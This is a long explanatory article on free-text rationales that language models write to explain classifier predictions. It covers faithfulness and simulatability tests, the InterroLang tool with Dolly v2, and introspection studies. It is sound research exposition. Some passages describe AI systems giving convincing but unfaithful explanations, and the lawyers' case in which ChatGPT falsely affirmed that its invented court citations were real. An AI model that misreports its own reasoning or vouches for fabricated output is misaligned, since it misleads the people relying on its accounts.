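# Free-text rationales written by language models as explanations of classifier predictions

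## What a generated rationale is and how explanations are judged

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed set, such as "offensive" or "not offensive". Most current classifiers are neural networks, and they return the label without a reason. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used language models to write the reason. A free-text rationale gives a reason for a prediction in ordinary sentences, and it may draw on words and background knowledge that the classified text does not contain. The model that writes it is the explainer. The rationale is a self-explanation if the explainer is the classifier itself, and external if it is a different model.

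Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) write in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that developers want explanations for debugging, checking safety before deployment, and finding hidden biases. These uses all require an explanation that is true of the classifier, not just a sensible comment on the text.

### One tweet, two explanations

In *InterroLang*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a chat system that answers users' questions about a classifier. One of their examples is a tweet from OLID, a benchmark of 14,100 tweets for detecting offensive language. The tweet calls a woman in the news fat, ugly and a liar, and accuses her of taking money from the Democrats and Iran. The label is "offensive", and the sample rationale reads: "The text includes multiple instances of insults related to body shaming."

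InterroLang also gives a feature attribution for the same tweet, which scores each word or sentence of the input by its estimated influence on the prediction. The highest-scoring words are "fat", "ugly" and "liar", and an interface would typically highlight them. InterroLang computes the scores with Integrated Gradients, a method that tracks how the classifier's output changes as the numerical representation of each word moves from a neutral baseline to its actual value. The attribution is therefore calculated from the classifier's own computations, though it is still an estimate.

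Two of the three highlighted words fit the rationale. The third, "liar", does not, because it is an insult unrelated to anyone's body. The rationale does, however, contain a general idea that the highlights lack. The highlights show that "fat" affected the prediction, but not whether "scrawny" would have. A reader of the rationale will guess that it would, and whether that is true depends on the classifier.

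For some tasks, highlights cannot give the reason for an answer. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith give the example of the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", whose correct answer is "have fun". No words in the question connect eating with friends to having fun. A person asked to explain the answer wrote that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time, which is common sense from outside the text.

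### From written explanations to prompted ones

The hamburger explanation comes from one of two early datasets that shaped the field. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, had 6,325 crowdworkers explain the labels in SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One worker explained why "A man is touching a truck" follows from a sentence about a man leaning over a pickup truck by writing "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected explanations for multiple-choice questions in the same way and called the result CoS-E, which is much noisier. For example, one worker explained the answer "cooties" with the words "american horror comedy film directed".

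In both projects, the workers knew the correct label before they wrote and had to explain why it was correct. No model's prediction was involved. A model trained on these texts therefore learns what a person would write to defend a correct answer.

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained Google's T5 language model on both datasets by adding an explanation after the label in the text it had to produce. For a film review that complains about the acting, the target was "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". By early 2021, Wiegreffe and Marasović had counted 65 datasets of explanations in *Teach Me to Explain*, including highlights, structured explanations and free text.

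Later work used few-shot prompting, where the user puts a few worked examples in the model's input and the model continues the pattern. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, gave GPT-3 between 8 and 24 examples per prompt and asked crowdworkers to compare its explanations with the human-written ones. On e-SNLI, these raters preferred the human explanations 63.6% of the time and GPT-3's 24.8%, with the rest ties. When the researchers replaced the crowdworker-written explanations in the prompt with careful ones of their own, the gap shrank to 49.6% against 40.7%, and GPT-3 beat the noisy CoS-E explanations 78.9% to 7.2%. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, built a benchmark called FEB from four existing datasets, with only 48 training examples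 per task. One dataset covers offensive social media posts, with explanations such as "This post is offensive because it implies that women can't drive". Human raters scored how well each explanation justified its label, from 0 to 100%. GPT-3's explanations averaged 51% and the human-written ones 76%.

This is all early work. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-3 that was not an instruction-following model, while current models write a fluent rationale on request without examples. The preference scores are weak evidence about the text that models produce now. The datasets are still in use, however. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained on e-SNLI and found that a small number of its examples prepared a model for unfamiliar datasets about as well as the full set.

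### Who writes the reason, and when

Here $x$ is the text, $y$ is the label and $z$ is the rationale. There are three ways to produce $z$, which differ in what the explainer already has available.

A model can generate $z$ from $x$ first, and then generate $y$ from both. Chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer, is the familiar form. For the tweet, the model might write, "The author mocks a woman's looks, mockery of looks is an insult, so the tweet is offensive." Camburu and colleagues built a stricter version in which the network that predicted the label received only $z$. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 83.96% to 81.71% at best, but the share of correct explanations in a hand-marked sample of test cases rose from about 35% to 64%. Rajani and colleagues gave the model both the question and the generated explanation, and accuracy rose from 63.8% to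 72.6%.

The model can also generate the answer $y$ from the input $x$ first, and then the rationale $z$ from $x$ and $y$. A rationale written after the prediction is fixed is called post-hoc. Rajani and colleagues generated post-hoc rationales by giving the model the question, the choices and the answer, followed by the word "because".

Surveys often add a further category for models that learn to predict and explain jointly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does. But language models produce text from left to right, so a joint model still has to put either the label or the reason first. The systems of Narang and colleagues and of Marasović and colleagues put the label first.

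The order of label and explanation can change the label itself. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), models had to support their labels with passages from a document. Switching the order significantly changed GPT-4's accuracy on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of label first, but made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5. Asking for supporting passages at all clearly improved both models' accuracy on two of the datasets. This complicates explaining a prediction that a model made without being asked for a reason. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make the general point that asking for an explanation may influence the decision it is supposed to explain.

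External rationales avoid that problem because a second model writes them after the classifier has finished. The explainer receives $x$ and $y$ and generates $z$. The language model Dolly v2 wrote rationales for InterroLang's classifiers in this way. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) use the same arrangement and note that it lets researchers generate one set of rationales per dataset and reuse it with every model they test.

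Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues gave GPT-3 the datasets' correct labels and prompted it to explain them. One prompt ended with a description of a dog carrying an object in the snow, the claim that the dog is asleep in its dog house, the label "false" and the word "why?". GPT-3 answered, "A dog cannot carry something while asleep". It also wrote competitive explanations for the correct answer on items it had itself answered wrongly, so a model can evidently explain a label it would not have chosen.

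### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

Many later papers take their definitions of plausibility and faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers measure it with ratings or by how closely the explanation matches one a person wrote. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what led the classifier to its prediction. A third criterion, simulatability, is how well an observer, called the simulator, can predict the classifier's output when given the explanation. The simulator may be a person or another model.

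An explanation can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose the classifier actually flags every tweet with two exclamation marks in a row, which the example tweet has. The body-shaming rationale would then be false but just as convincing. A simulator who believed it would also make a wrong prediction, expecting the tweet to pass without the words "fat" and "ugly" when the classifier would still flag it.

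The rationale "The label came from adding up many small contributions from all the words" is roughly accurate for many neural networks. But people would not accept it as a good reason, and it does not help a simulator predict the classifier's output.

An explainer can score well on simulatability even if its explanations are absurd and have no connection to the cause of the prediction. For example, it could attach "This tweet is about gardening" to every tweet labelled offensive and "This tweet is about cooking" to all the others. A reader who noticed the pattern could predict every label. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a similar case with highlights. Their fictional system marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with it because they trust the nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to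 do with how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that it gives the model's actual reasons. *State over Tokens* (2025) raises the same concern about chains of thought, which can show valid reasoning but omit factors that affected the answer. An explanation that is faithful but implausible is less dangerous. If the classifier flags a harmless tweet about a "fat cat" because of the word "fat", a rationale that names the word is faithful, and readers will see that the label is wrong.

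Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging a rationale's faithfulness by asking people whether it looks right, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject users' improved performance at their own task as evidence, for the reason the punctuation example illustrates. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless bases a test of faithfulness on prediction, on the principle that anyone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's answers to similar inputs. If a model's diagnosis of heart disease flips when only the patient's age changes, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. The gardening sentences would fail that test because they carry no information about how the model would label an edited tweet. The result of a prediction test therefore depends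 heavily on what the simulator has to predict.

### Simulation tests and simulatability gain

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two tasks. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, people receive an input, the output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the counterfactual task to make it easier to run at scale. In their version, the experimenter edits the input, and people use the explanation for the original input to predict the model's output on the edited one. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, and Mayne and colleagues follow this design.

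In forward simulation, the simulator reads the tweet and the sentence about body shaming and can easily answer "offensive". A counterfactual test might remove "fat" and "ugly" but keep "liar". The rationale now points towards "not offensive", while the attribution is still consistent with "offensive" because one of the three top words remains. Running the classifier on the edited tweet shows which label it actually gives. If a threat replaces the insults instead, the sentence about body shaming supports neither label. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) excludes such cases when it scores how often the simulator was right.

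A simulator's raw accuracy can mislead, because most readers would call this tweet offensive with no explanation at all. The usual remedy is to test the simulator twice and subtract:

$$\text{simulatability gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with explanation}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}$$

Suppose a simulator gets 85 out of 100 labels right from the tweets alone and 91 with rationales. The gain is 6 percentage points, so reporting only the 91% accuracy would make the rationales seem more helpful than they were. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest possible gain, here 15 points, which gives 0.4. On that scale, 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they did not help, and a negative number means they made it less accurate.

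Subtraction does not remove label leakage, where an explanation reveals the predicted label, so the simulator need not understand anything else. A simulator that reads "Insults related to body shaming" can guess the label "offensive" without seeing the tweet. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to guess the SNLI label from the human-written explanation alone, without either sentence, and it was right 96.83% of the time. Hase and Bansal kept leakage out of their forward test by having people predict outputs on inputs other than the explained ones. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score that controls for leakage. A leaked label helps much less in a counterfactual test, since the simulator already knows the output on the original tweet and has to predict the output on a different one.

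## How Dolly v2 was used to write rationales for three text classifiers

A group led by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence published InterroLang, the chat system behind the body-shaming example, in December 2023. Feldhus and colleagues adapted it from TalkToModel, an earlier system for asking questions about models of numerical tables. They chose a chat format so that users could ask further questions when a single explanation doesn't help, such as when the highest-scoring "word" in a feature attribution is a punctuation mark.

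A user might type, "In natural language, why is this text hateful?" A small language model converts the question into a command similar to a database query, and the system runs it and shows the result in the chat window. On questions that study participants typed, the best converter got the command exactly right 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the dataset.

For most commands, InterroLang inserts computed values into a sentence the researchers wrote beforehand. TalkToModel uses such templates because they prevent a language model from making things up. Free-text rationales are the exception in InterroLang, because a language model writes the whole reply.

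### From a label to a stored rationale

The "rationalize" command requests a free-text rationale. The classifier first labels the text. A prompt then combines the text, the classifier's label and an instruction to explain that label, and a language model writes the explanation. Because the prompt contains the classifier's label rather than the correct one from the dataset, the language model has to justify a wrong label whenever the classifier makes a mistake.

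Feldhus and colleagues built two versions of the rationale generator. The baseline used GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts during training), with no worked examples in its prompt. For the improved version, they had ChatGPT write some plausible rationales and put these in the prompt of Dolly-v2-3B as examples to imitate when writing the tool's rationales. Feldhus, Wang and colleagues list only Dolly v2 for this job in the project's slides, *Exploring NLP Models and Datasets through Dialogue-based Explanations*.

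The researchers generated the rationales for all three datasets in advance and stored them, which makes replies fast. A user can type in a new sentence and get a prediction, a feature attribution or similar examples for it, but not a rationale. The stored rationales also cannot take into account what the user has already asked.

### The classifiers that made the predictions

Dolly wrote rationales for predictions made by three other networks. All three were of the same type as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers commonly adapt BERT to classification by training it on labeled examples.

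| Dataset | Input | Labels | Classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | a question and a Wikipedia paragraph | yes, no | DistilBERT | 72.11% accuracy |
| OLID | a tweet | offensive, non-offensive | multilingual BERT | 81.42% accuracy |
| DailyDialog | a turn in an everyday conversation | inform, question, directive, commissive | BERT-type model | 68.7% F1 |

Feldhus and colleagues chose DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, partly because it makes more errors, which gives users more to ask about. It answered 912 of the 3,270 BoolQ validation questions incorrectly, so more than a quarter of the BoolQ predictions that needed a rationale were wrong.

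The OLID score is less impressive than it looks because a program that labeled every tweet non-offensive would be right about 65% of the time.

The DailyDialog classifier identifies what a speaker is doing in a conversation. A request or a suggestion is a directive, for example, and accepting or rejecting one is a commissive. The researchers trained this classifier on only 1,000 of the dataset's 13,118 dialogues. Its score is an F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the classifier's uses of a label that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of the true cases of that label that it finds):

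$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

### What Dolly v2 is

Databricks, an American data and AI company, released two generations of Dolly less than three weeks apart in the spring of 2023. To make the first, Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023, *Hello Dolly*) trained a two-year-old open model with 6 billion parameters for 30 minutes on instructions paired with good responses. This training, called instruction tuning, teaches a model that only continues text to carry out requests. When asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, the original model produced a jumble of remarks about his life and work, but after the training it wrote a letter. GPT-Neo, InterroLang's baseline explainer, had not been instruction-tuned.

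The first Dolly was trained on instructions that a Stanford project had generated with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms seek to prevent customers from using its output to build competitors. Companies therefore probably could not use Dolly commercially. According to Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023), more than 5,000 employees wrote 15,000 new pairs of prompts and responses to solve this problem. The company released Dolly v2, trained on those pairs, on April 12, 2023.

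Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* lists three models, with 12 billion, 6.9 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. All three are based on Pythia, EleutherAI's family of open models, and have an MIT license, which permits commercial use. InterroLang used the smallest, which is labeled 3B. The prompts written by Databricks employees cover tasks such as brainstorming, summarizing, classifying and answering questions, but the card does not list explaining another model's predictions as one of the tasks.

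Dolly v2 was a weak model even when it was new. Databricks wrote that the 12-billion-parameter version was not state of the art and struggled with complex prompts, factual errors and hallucination. The version in InterroLang has less than a quarter as many parameters. It scored 57.6% on BoolQ in Databricks' tests, below the 63.8% of the Pythia model it was made from and the 72.11% of the classifier whose answers it explained. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained specifically for BoolQ. But each question has only two possible answers, so if both scores come from the same questions, the two models must disagree on at least 14% of them, and for those Dolly had to give reasons for an answer it would not have chosen.

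Databricks released *dolly-v2-3b* in 2023, and its change history ends that June. Later models have long surpassed it, so Dolly's rationales are poor evidence of how well a current model would write them.

### Why the researchers used an open model

Feldhus and colleagues give several reasons for not building InterroLang around ChatGPT. Most methods for explaining a model need its parameters, training data or gradients (which measure how the output responds to small changes), and OpenAI does not provide these for ChatGPT. At the time, users also could not connect other models to ChatGPT for it to explain. Finally, the researchers wanted to build InterroLang entirely from readily available tools.

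Integrated Gradients requires access to a classifier's internals, which is a good reason to choose open classifiers. That reason does not apply to the explainer, because the rationale pipeline uses only Dolly's input and output text. The wish for readily available components is a better reason for choosing Dolly.

The researchers also used ChatGPT to write the sample rationales and to generate extra data for training the question converters, because they found a "large qualitative gap" between it and open models such as Dolly and GPT-Neo. They expected to replace it once a good enough open model appeared. Databricks had paid for new training data to keep OpenAI's output out of Dolly v2, but InterroLang's prompt to Dolly included the sample rationales from ChatGPT.

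### The other explanations in the tool

InterroLang has five other ways to explain a single prediction, and its user study compared them with the rationales:

- Token-level attribution scores single words or pieces of words, as in the tweet example.
- Sentence-level attribution combines those scores into one score per sentence.
- Counterfactuals are edited versions of the text that receive a different label, and a program called Polyjuice, built on GPT-2, writes them.
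- Adversarial examples replace a few words in order to trick the classifier into a wrong prediction.
- Similar examples are the texts in the training data closest in meaning to the one in question.

The last of these is a substitute for influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction but take a great deal of computation. Measuring closeness in meaning takes little computation, but a similar text may not have affected the prediction.

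Users can also ask about the classifier or the dataset as a whole. They can see how often the classifier is wrong, which words matter most across all texts, or how many examples have each label.

A sample conversation about BoolQ shows some of these explanations. The question is whether an interstate goes from coast to coast, and the paragraph describes U.S. Route 20. Three of the five highest-scoring tokens are fragments of the word "discontinuity". The adversarial example changes "goes" to "die" in the question, and the classifier switches from 99% confidence in "true" to more than 99% confidence in "false". Polyjuice also finds an edit that flips the label, but it changes so much, including "Idaho" to "Texas" and "US 20" to "US 2000", that a user cannot tell which change flipped it. These outputs are awkward to read, but the adversarial example shows that the classifier's answer can depend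 on a single badly chosen verb, which a fluent rationale about American highways would not have revealed.

### LLMCheckup: one model for every job

Several of the same researchers soon replaced this collection of models with a single language model in the chat tool *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024). The model interprets the user's question, makes the prediction, explains it and writes the reply. Its rationales are therefore self-explanations, whereas Dolly explained other models' predictions. Users can also request a rationale for text they enter and choose among several chain-of-thought prompts.

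Wang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two tasks, checking claims about COVID-19 and answering commonsense questions. It supports five open models, from Falcon with 1 billion parameters to Stable Beluga 2 with 70 billion. One is Pythia-2.8B, from which Databricks made the version of Dolly used in InterroLang. The researchers generally advise against using Pythia-2.8B because it is so small.

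The new design was mainly meant to simplify the engineering, and the tests reflect this. On 119 user questions, Stable Beluga 2 produced the correct command 67% of the time with an older method and 88% with a new one, which asks the model to choose an operation and then fill in the details. Pythia improved from 52% to 76%. The researchers left user studies for later, so these results show that one model can run the tool, but not that its rationales are better than Dolly's.

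### Rationales for different reading levels

In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) tested whether language models can adjust the difficulty of their explanations for different readers. They used four open models, including Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, and four datasets covering medical claims, hate speech, abusive posts and pairs of sentences. Each model made its own predictions and explained them in three sentences, for a student in college, high school, middle school or sixth grade.

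The researchers measured difficulty mainly with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

$$\text{FRE} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. The models wrote more simply for younger readers, but the differences were smaller than the researchers had asked for, and most rationales stayed near the middle of the scale.

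Hsu and colleagues assumed that the reading level requested in the prompt does not affect how a model reaches its decision. They reasoned that if the rationale changes with the reading level anyway, it resembles ordinary generated text more than a record of the decision. Such a change is only weak evidence against the rationales, because a person can also explain one true reason in simple or difficult words. A comparison with reference explanations suggested that the meaning mostly stayed the same across levels.

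The assumption itself is also open to question, because the requested style of the explanation may have affected some of Llama-3's decisions. On the abusive posts, three of the four models became steadily less accurate as the requested level fell. Llama-3 dropped from 60.6% for college students to 55.6% for sixth graders. The figures for the other two, Mistral and Mixtral, are less reliable because, unlike Llama-3, they often broke the required output format on this dataset, and the researchers had to discard up to 70% of their answers. The researchers describe the predictions as consistent, and accuracy never varied by more than about 5 percentage points between levels.

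Five annotators with backgrounds in computational linguistics or machine learning then read 200 of the hate speech rationales by Mistral and Llama-3. They identified the requested reading level 23.7% of the time, no better than guessing among four options. On a four-point scale, they rated the rationales 2.98 for coherence and 2.86 for informativeness on average. The researchers conclude that people prefer roughly high-school difficulty. However, average coherence differed by less than a tenth of a point between levels, and the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

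After reading the rationales, the annotators accepted the model's label 78.3% of the time. Both models were right on only about 51% of the full dataset, so the annotators probably accepted many labels that the dataset counts as wrong. Some of that gap may come from the dataset, since people often disagree about what counts as hate speech. The rationales may also have led the annotators to accept some of the labels, but nobody judged the same posts without rationales, so the study does not show how often this happened.

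## What can be concluded from how a rationale is produced

Determining whether a rationale is faithful usually takes an experiment, but the faithfulness of external rationales can be partly judged from how the explainer produces them. In the prompts that InterroLang gave to Dolly, only the predicted label came from the classifier.

### One rationale for two classifiers

Let $\hat{y}$ be the label that a classifier predicts for a text $x$, and let $\theta$ stand for everything inside the classifier, including its parameters and the steps that lead from $x$ to $\hat{y}$. An external explainer draws its rationale $z$ from a probability distribution that depends on $x$ and $\hat{y}$ but not on $\theta$:

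$$p(z \mid x, \hat{y}, \theta) = p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

In other words, given the text and the label, the rationale is independent of the classifier's internals.

Suppose classifier A flags every text that contains the word "ugly", and classifier B flags every text that insults a person. Both flag "she is ugly". The explainer gets the same prompt in both cases and might answer, "The text insults a woman's appearance." That explains why B flagged the text, but not why A did. A more capable explainer would have the same problem, because the prompt doesn't indicate which classifier made the prediction.

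A reader who wants to know which classifier is running therefore learns nothing from the rationale. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(A \mid x, \hat{y}, z) = \frac{P(z \mid x, \hat{y}, A)\; P(A \mid x, \hat{y})}{P(z \mid x, \hat{y})} = P(A \mid x, \hat{y})$$

The two terms containing $z$ cancel because the explainer is equally likely to write $z$ for either classifier. Someone who thought A and B equally likely before reading the rationale should still think so afterwards, however convincing it is.

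To tell the classifiers apart, one has to run them on a text where they disagree, such as "An ugly defeat for the team", which A flags and B does not. An explainer that has to justify A's label might claim that the sentence humiliates the players, or it might guess that the word "ugly" triggered the label. That guess would be correct, but the explainer would have inferred it from one strange label, and most labels are not strange enough to allow such an inference.

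This argument does not apply to feature attributions, because their calculation uses $\theta$. But attributions can be consistent with more than one explanation of a classifier's predictions. Feldhus and colleagues give a sample answer in which the most influential words for the hate speech label across OLID are "dumb", a swear word and "ugly". A keyword classifier would produce a list like that, but a classifier that detects insults could too, because people use these words as insults.

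### Why the rationale might be true anyway

A rationale produced independently of the classifier can still be correct. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to explain a model's decisions, and conclude only that such systems offer no guarantee of faithfulness. If people labeled the classifier's training data, the classifier may have learned roughly the criteria people use. An explainer trained on human writing will tend to name the same criteria, and its rationale will then be correct even though it had no information about the classifier.

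There is some evidence that shared common sense can help explanations match choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) asked language models from the Qwen3 family to make choices and report how much weight they gave each attribute. Before any special training, all but the smallest model gave reports that matched their choices better than chance. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the reports. These were self-reports, but the same common sense should also help an outside model give reports that match the choices.

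This defense is weakest where the classifier makes mistakes. If a classifier flags a harmless sentence, it has probably used a criterion that people would not use, and a rationale built from human criteria is likely to miss it. Developers looking for bugs are mostly interested in these cases.

One could also show the explainer many of the classifier's predictions. A list of labeled texts that included the sentence about the defeat would count against B, and a good explainer could work out that "ugly" was the trigger. The rationales would still depend only on the classifier's behavior, so two classifiers that agreed on the whole list would get the same ones. But the longer and more varied the list, the fewer classifiers would agree on all of it. Dolly had no such list, only a few sample rationales to imitate.

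Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies what the model does, so there will always be inputs on which the two don't match. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs. Suppose 95 of 100 tweets containing "ugly" insult a person and the other five are about sport or the weather. Someone who believed the insult rationale would predict A's label correctly on 95 of them. That may be good enough for a moderator who wants a rough idea of what the classifier flags, but not for a developer trying to find out why sports fans keep complaining. In either case, somebody has to run the classifier on other texts to get that figure.

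### The assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they spell out without defending.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. External rationales can fail this test only through random variation in wording, because the same labels lead to the same prompts. The assumption also implies that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own. The insult rationale fails this second test for classifier A on the sentence about the defeat.

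The *prediction assumption* is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs that have similar outputs. One such pair of explanations is enough to disprove faithfulness, but proving it would mean checking a huge number of inputs.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that each part contributes independently. Researchers rely on it when they delete the highest-scoring words from a text to see whether the label changes. The assumption suits highlights better than free-text rationales, which often do not refer to particular words.

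Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three holds for language models that explain themselves. The same model can give different answers and explanations in two runs on the same input. Removing a comma can change its prediction, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar. A model may also keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses it is removed from the text. Variation between runs is a difficulty for self-explanations, but it matters less for classifiers like InterroLang's, which normally give one fixed label per text.

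### Sarkar's argument about self-explanations

When a language model explains its own prediction, the same parameters produce the label and the rationale. The independence equation no longer applies, so the rationale could in principle reflect how the model reached its answer, but sharing parameters doesn't establish that it does.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a language model's explanation of its answer does not show how the answer was produced. To explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts one word after another, as it does for any other request. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, parameters or internal activity that produced the answer. If the model cannot access these when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it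 comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe.

According to Sarkar, asking for an answer and an explanation in a single prompt, such as "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer", may lead the model to give a better-justified answer, but the explanation still has no basis in the mechanism that produced the answer.

Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it said yes and claimed that the case was in legal databases. The incident shows how readily people accept a model's confirmation of its own output. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the lawyers asked whether the case existed, not how ChatGPT had arrived at the citation.

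The argument depends on the model having no access to the relevant information, an empirical claim that several groups have tested. Many of them start from what *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) and others call the privileged access hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, states it roughly as follows: when asked in the right way, a model can access facts about its own computation that nobody could reliably recover from its behavior.

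### Models that predict their own output

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model knows things about itself that another model cannot learn by watching it. They asked models hypothetical questions, such as what the second letter of their answer would be if they had to continue a list of animals. The models had to reply without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then gave each model the list itself and checked whether its prediction was right.

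Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behavior. They tested all the models on types of task that had not appeared in the training.

| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
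|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

Binder and colleagues also changed the behavior of the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself, by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about hypothetical situations. On prompts where its behavior had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. Memorized facts about the old model could not easily produce that result.

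The advantage disappeared on other tasks. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

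That last result supports the idea of an explainer that learns from many predictions. A classifier's rule, such as flagging the word "ugly", seems more like a general tendency to give in to pressure than like the second letter of one answer, so an outside model might well find it with enough examples.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model simply because the two differ in training data or in what they learn easily. Binder and colleagues tested pairs of models in both directions, which rules out the possibility that the self-prediction advantage arises because one model is more capable, but each model's own habits may still be the easiest for it to learn.

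The other doubt concerns how the model makes its predictions. Binder and colleagues suggest that it may internally simulate its answer and then read off the second letter of that answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) accept that this would count as privileged access, but not as the model representing its own states. The distinction matters for rationales because a classifier could predict its own output without knowing what caused it. If classifier A were a language model, it could correctly predict that it would flag "An ugly defeat for the team" by running its usual process on the sentence, without knowing that the word "ugly" was the cause.

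Explanations may still carry some of this self-knowledge, since Mayne and colleagues found that a model's self-explanations predict its behavior better than explanations by other models that gave the same answer. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a finding that models estimate their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than that of other models.

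### Reports about internal states

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, examined the internal states of Claude models directly. Lindsey first recorded the models' activations, the numbers their layers compute while processing text. To get a pattern for a concept such as "dust", Lindsey took the activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

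With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting an injection of "ocean" but still mentioned the concept: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

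Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to Sarkar's argument. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its account of an earlier output therefore depended on earlier internal activity as well as the visible text, which Sarkar's argument does not allow for.

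Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, the state must not influence the report through the model's own written output, and the model must internally represent that it is in that state. The experiments do not directly demonstrate the fourth condition. Lindsey also warns that injecting thoughts into a model creates an unnatural situation, that the models still usually fail, and that they may have made up details such as how the injected thought "felt".

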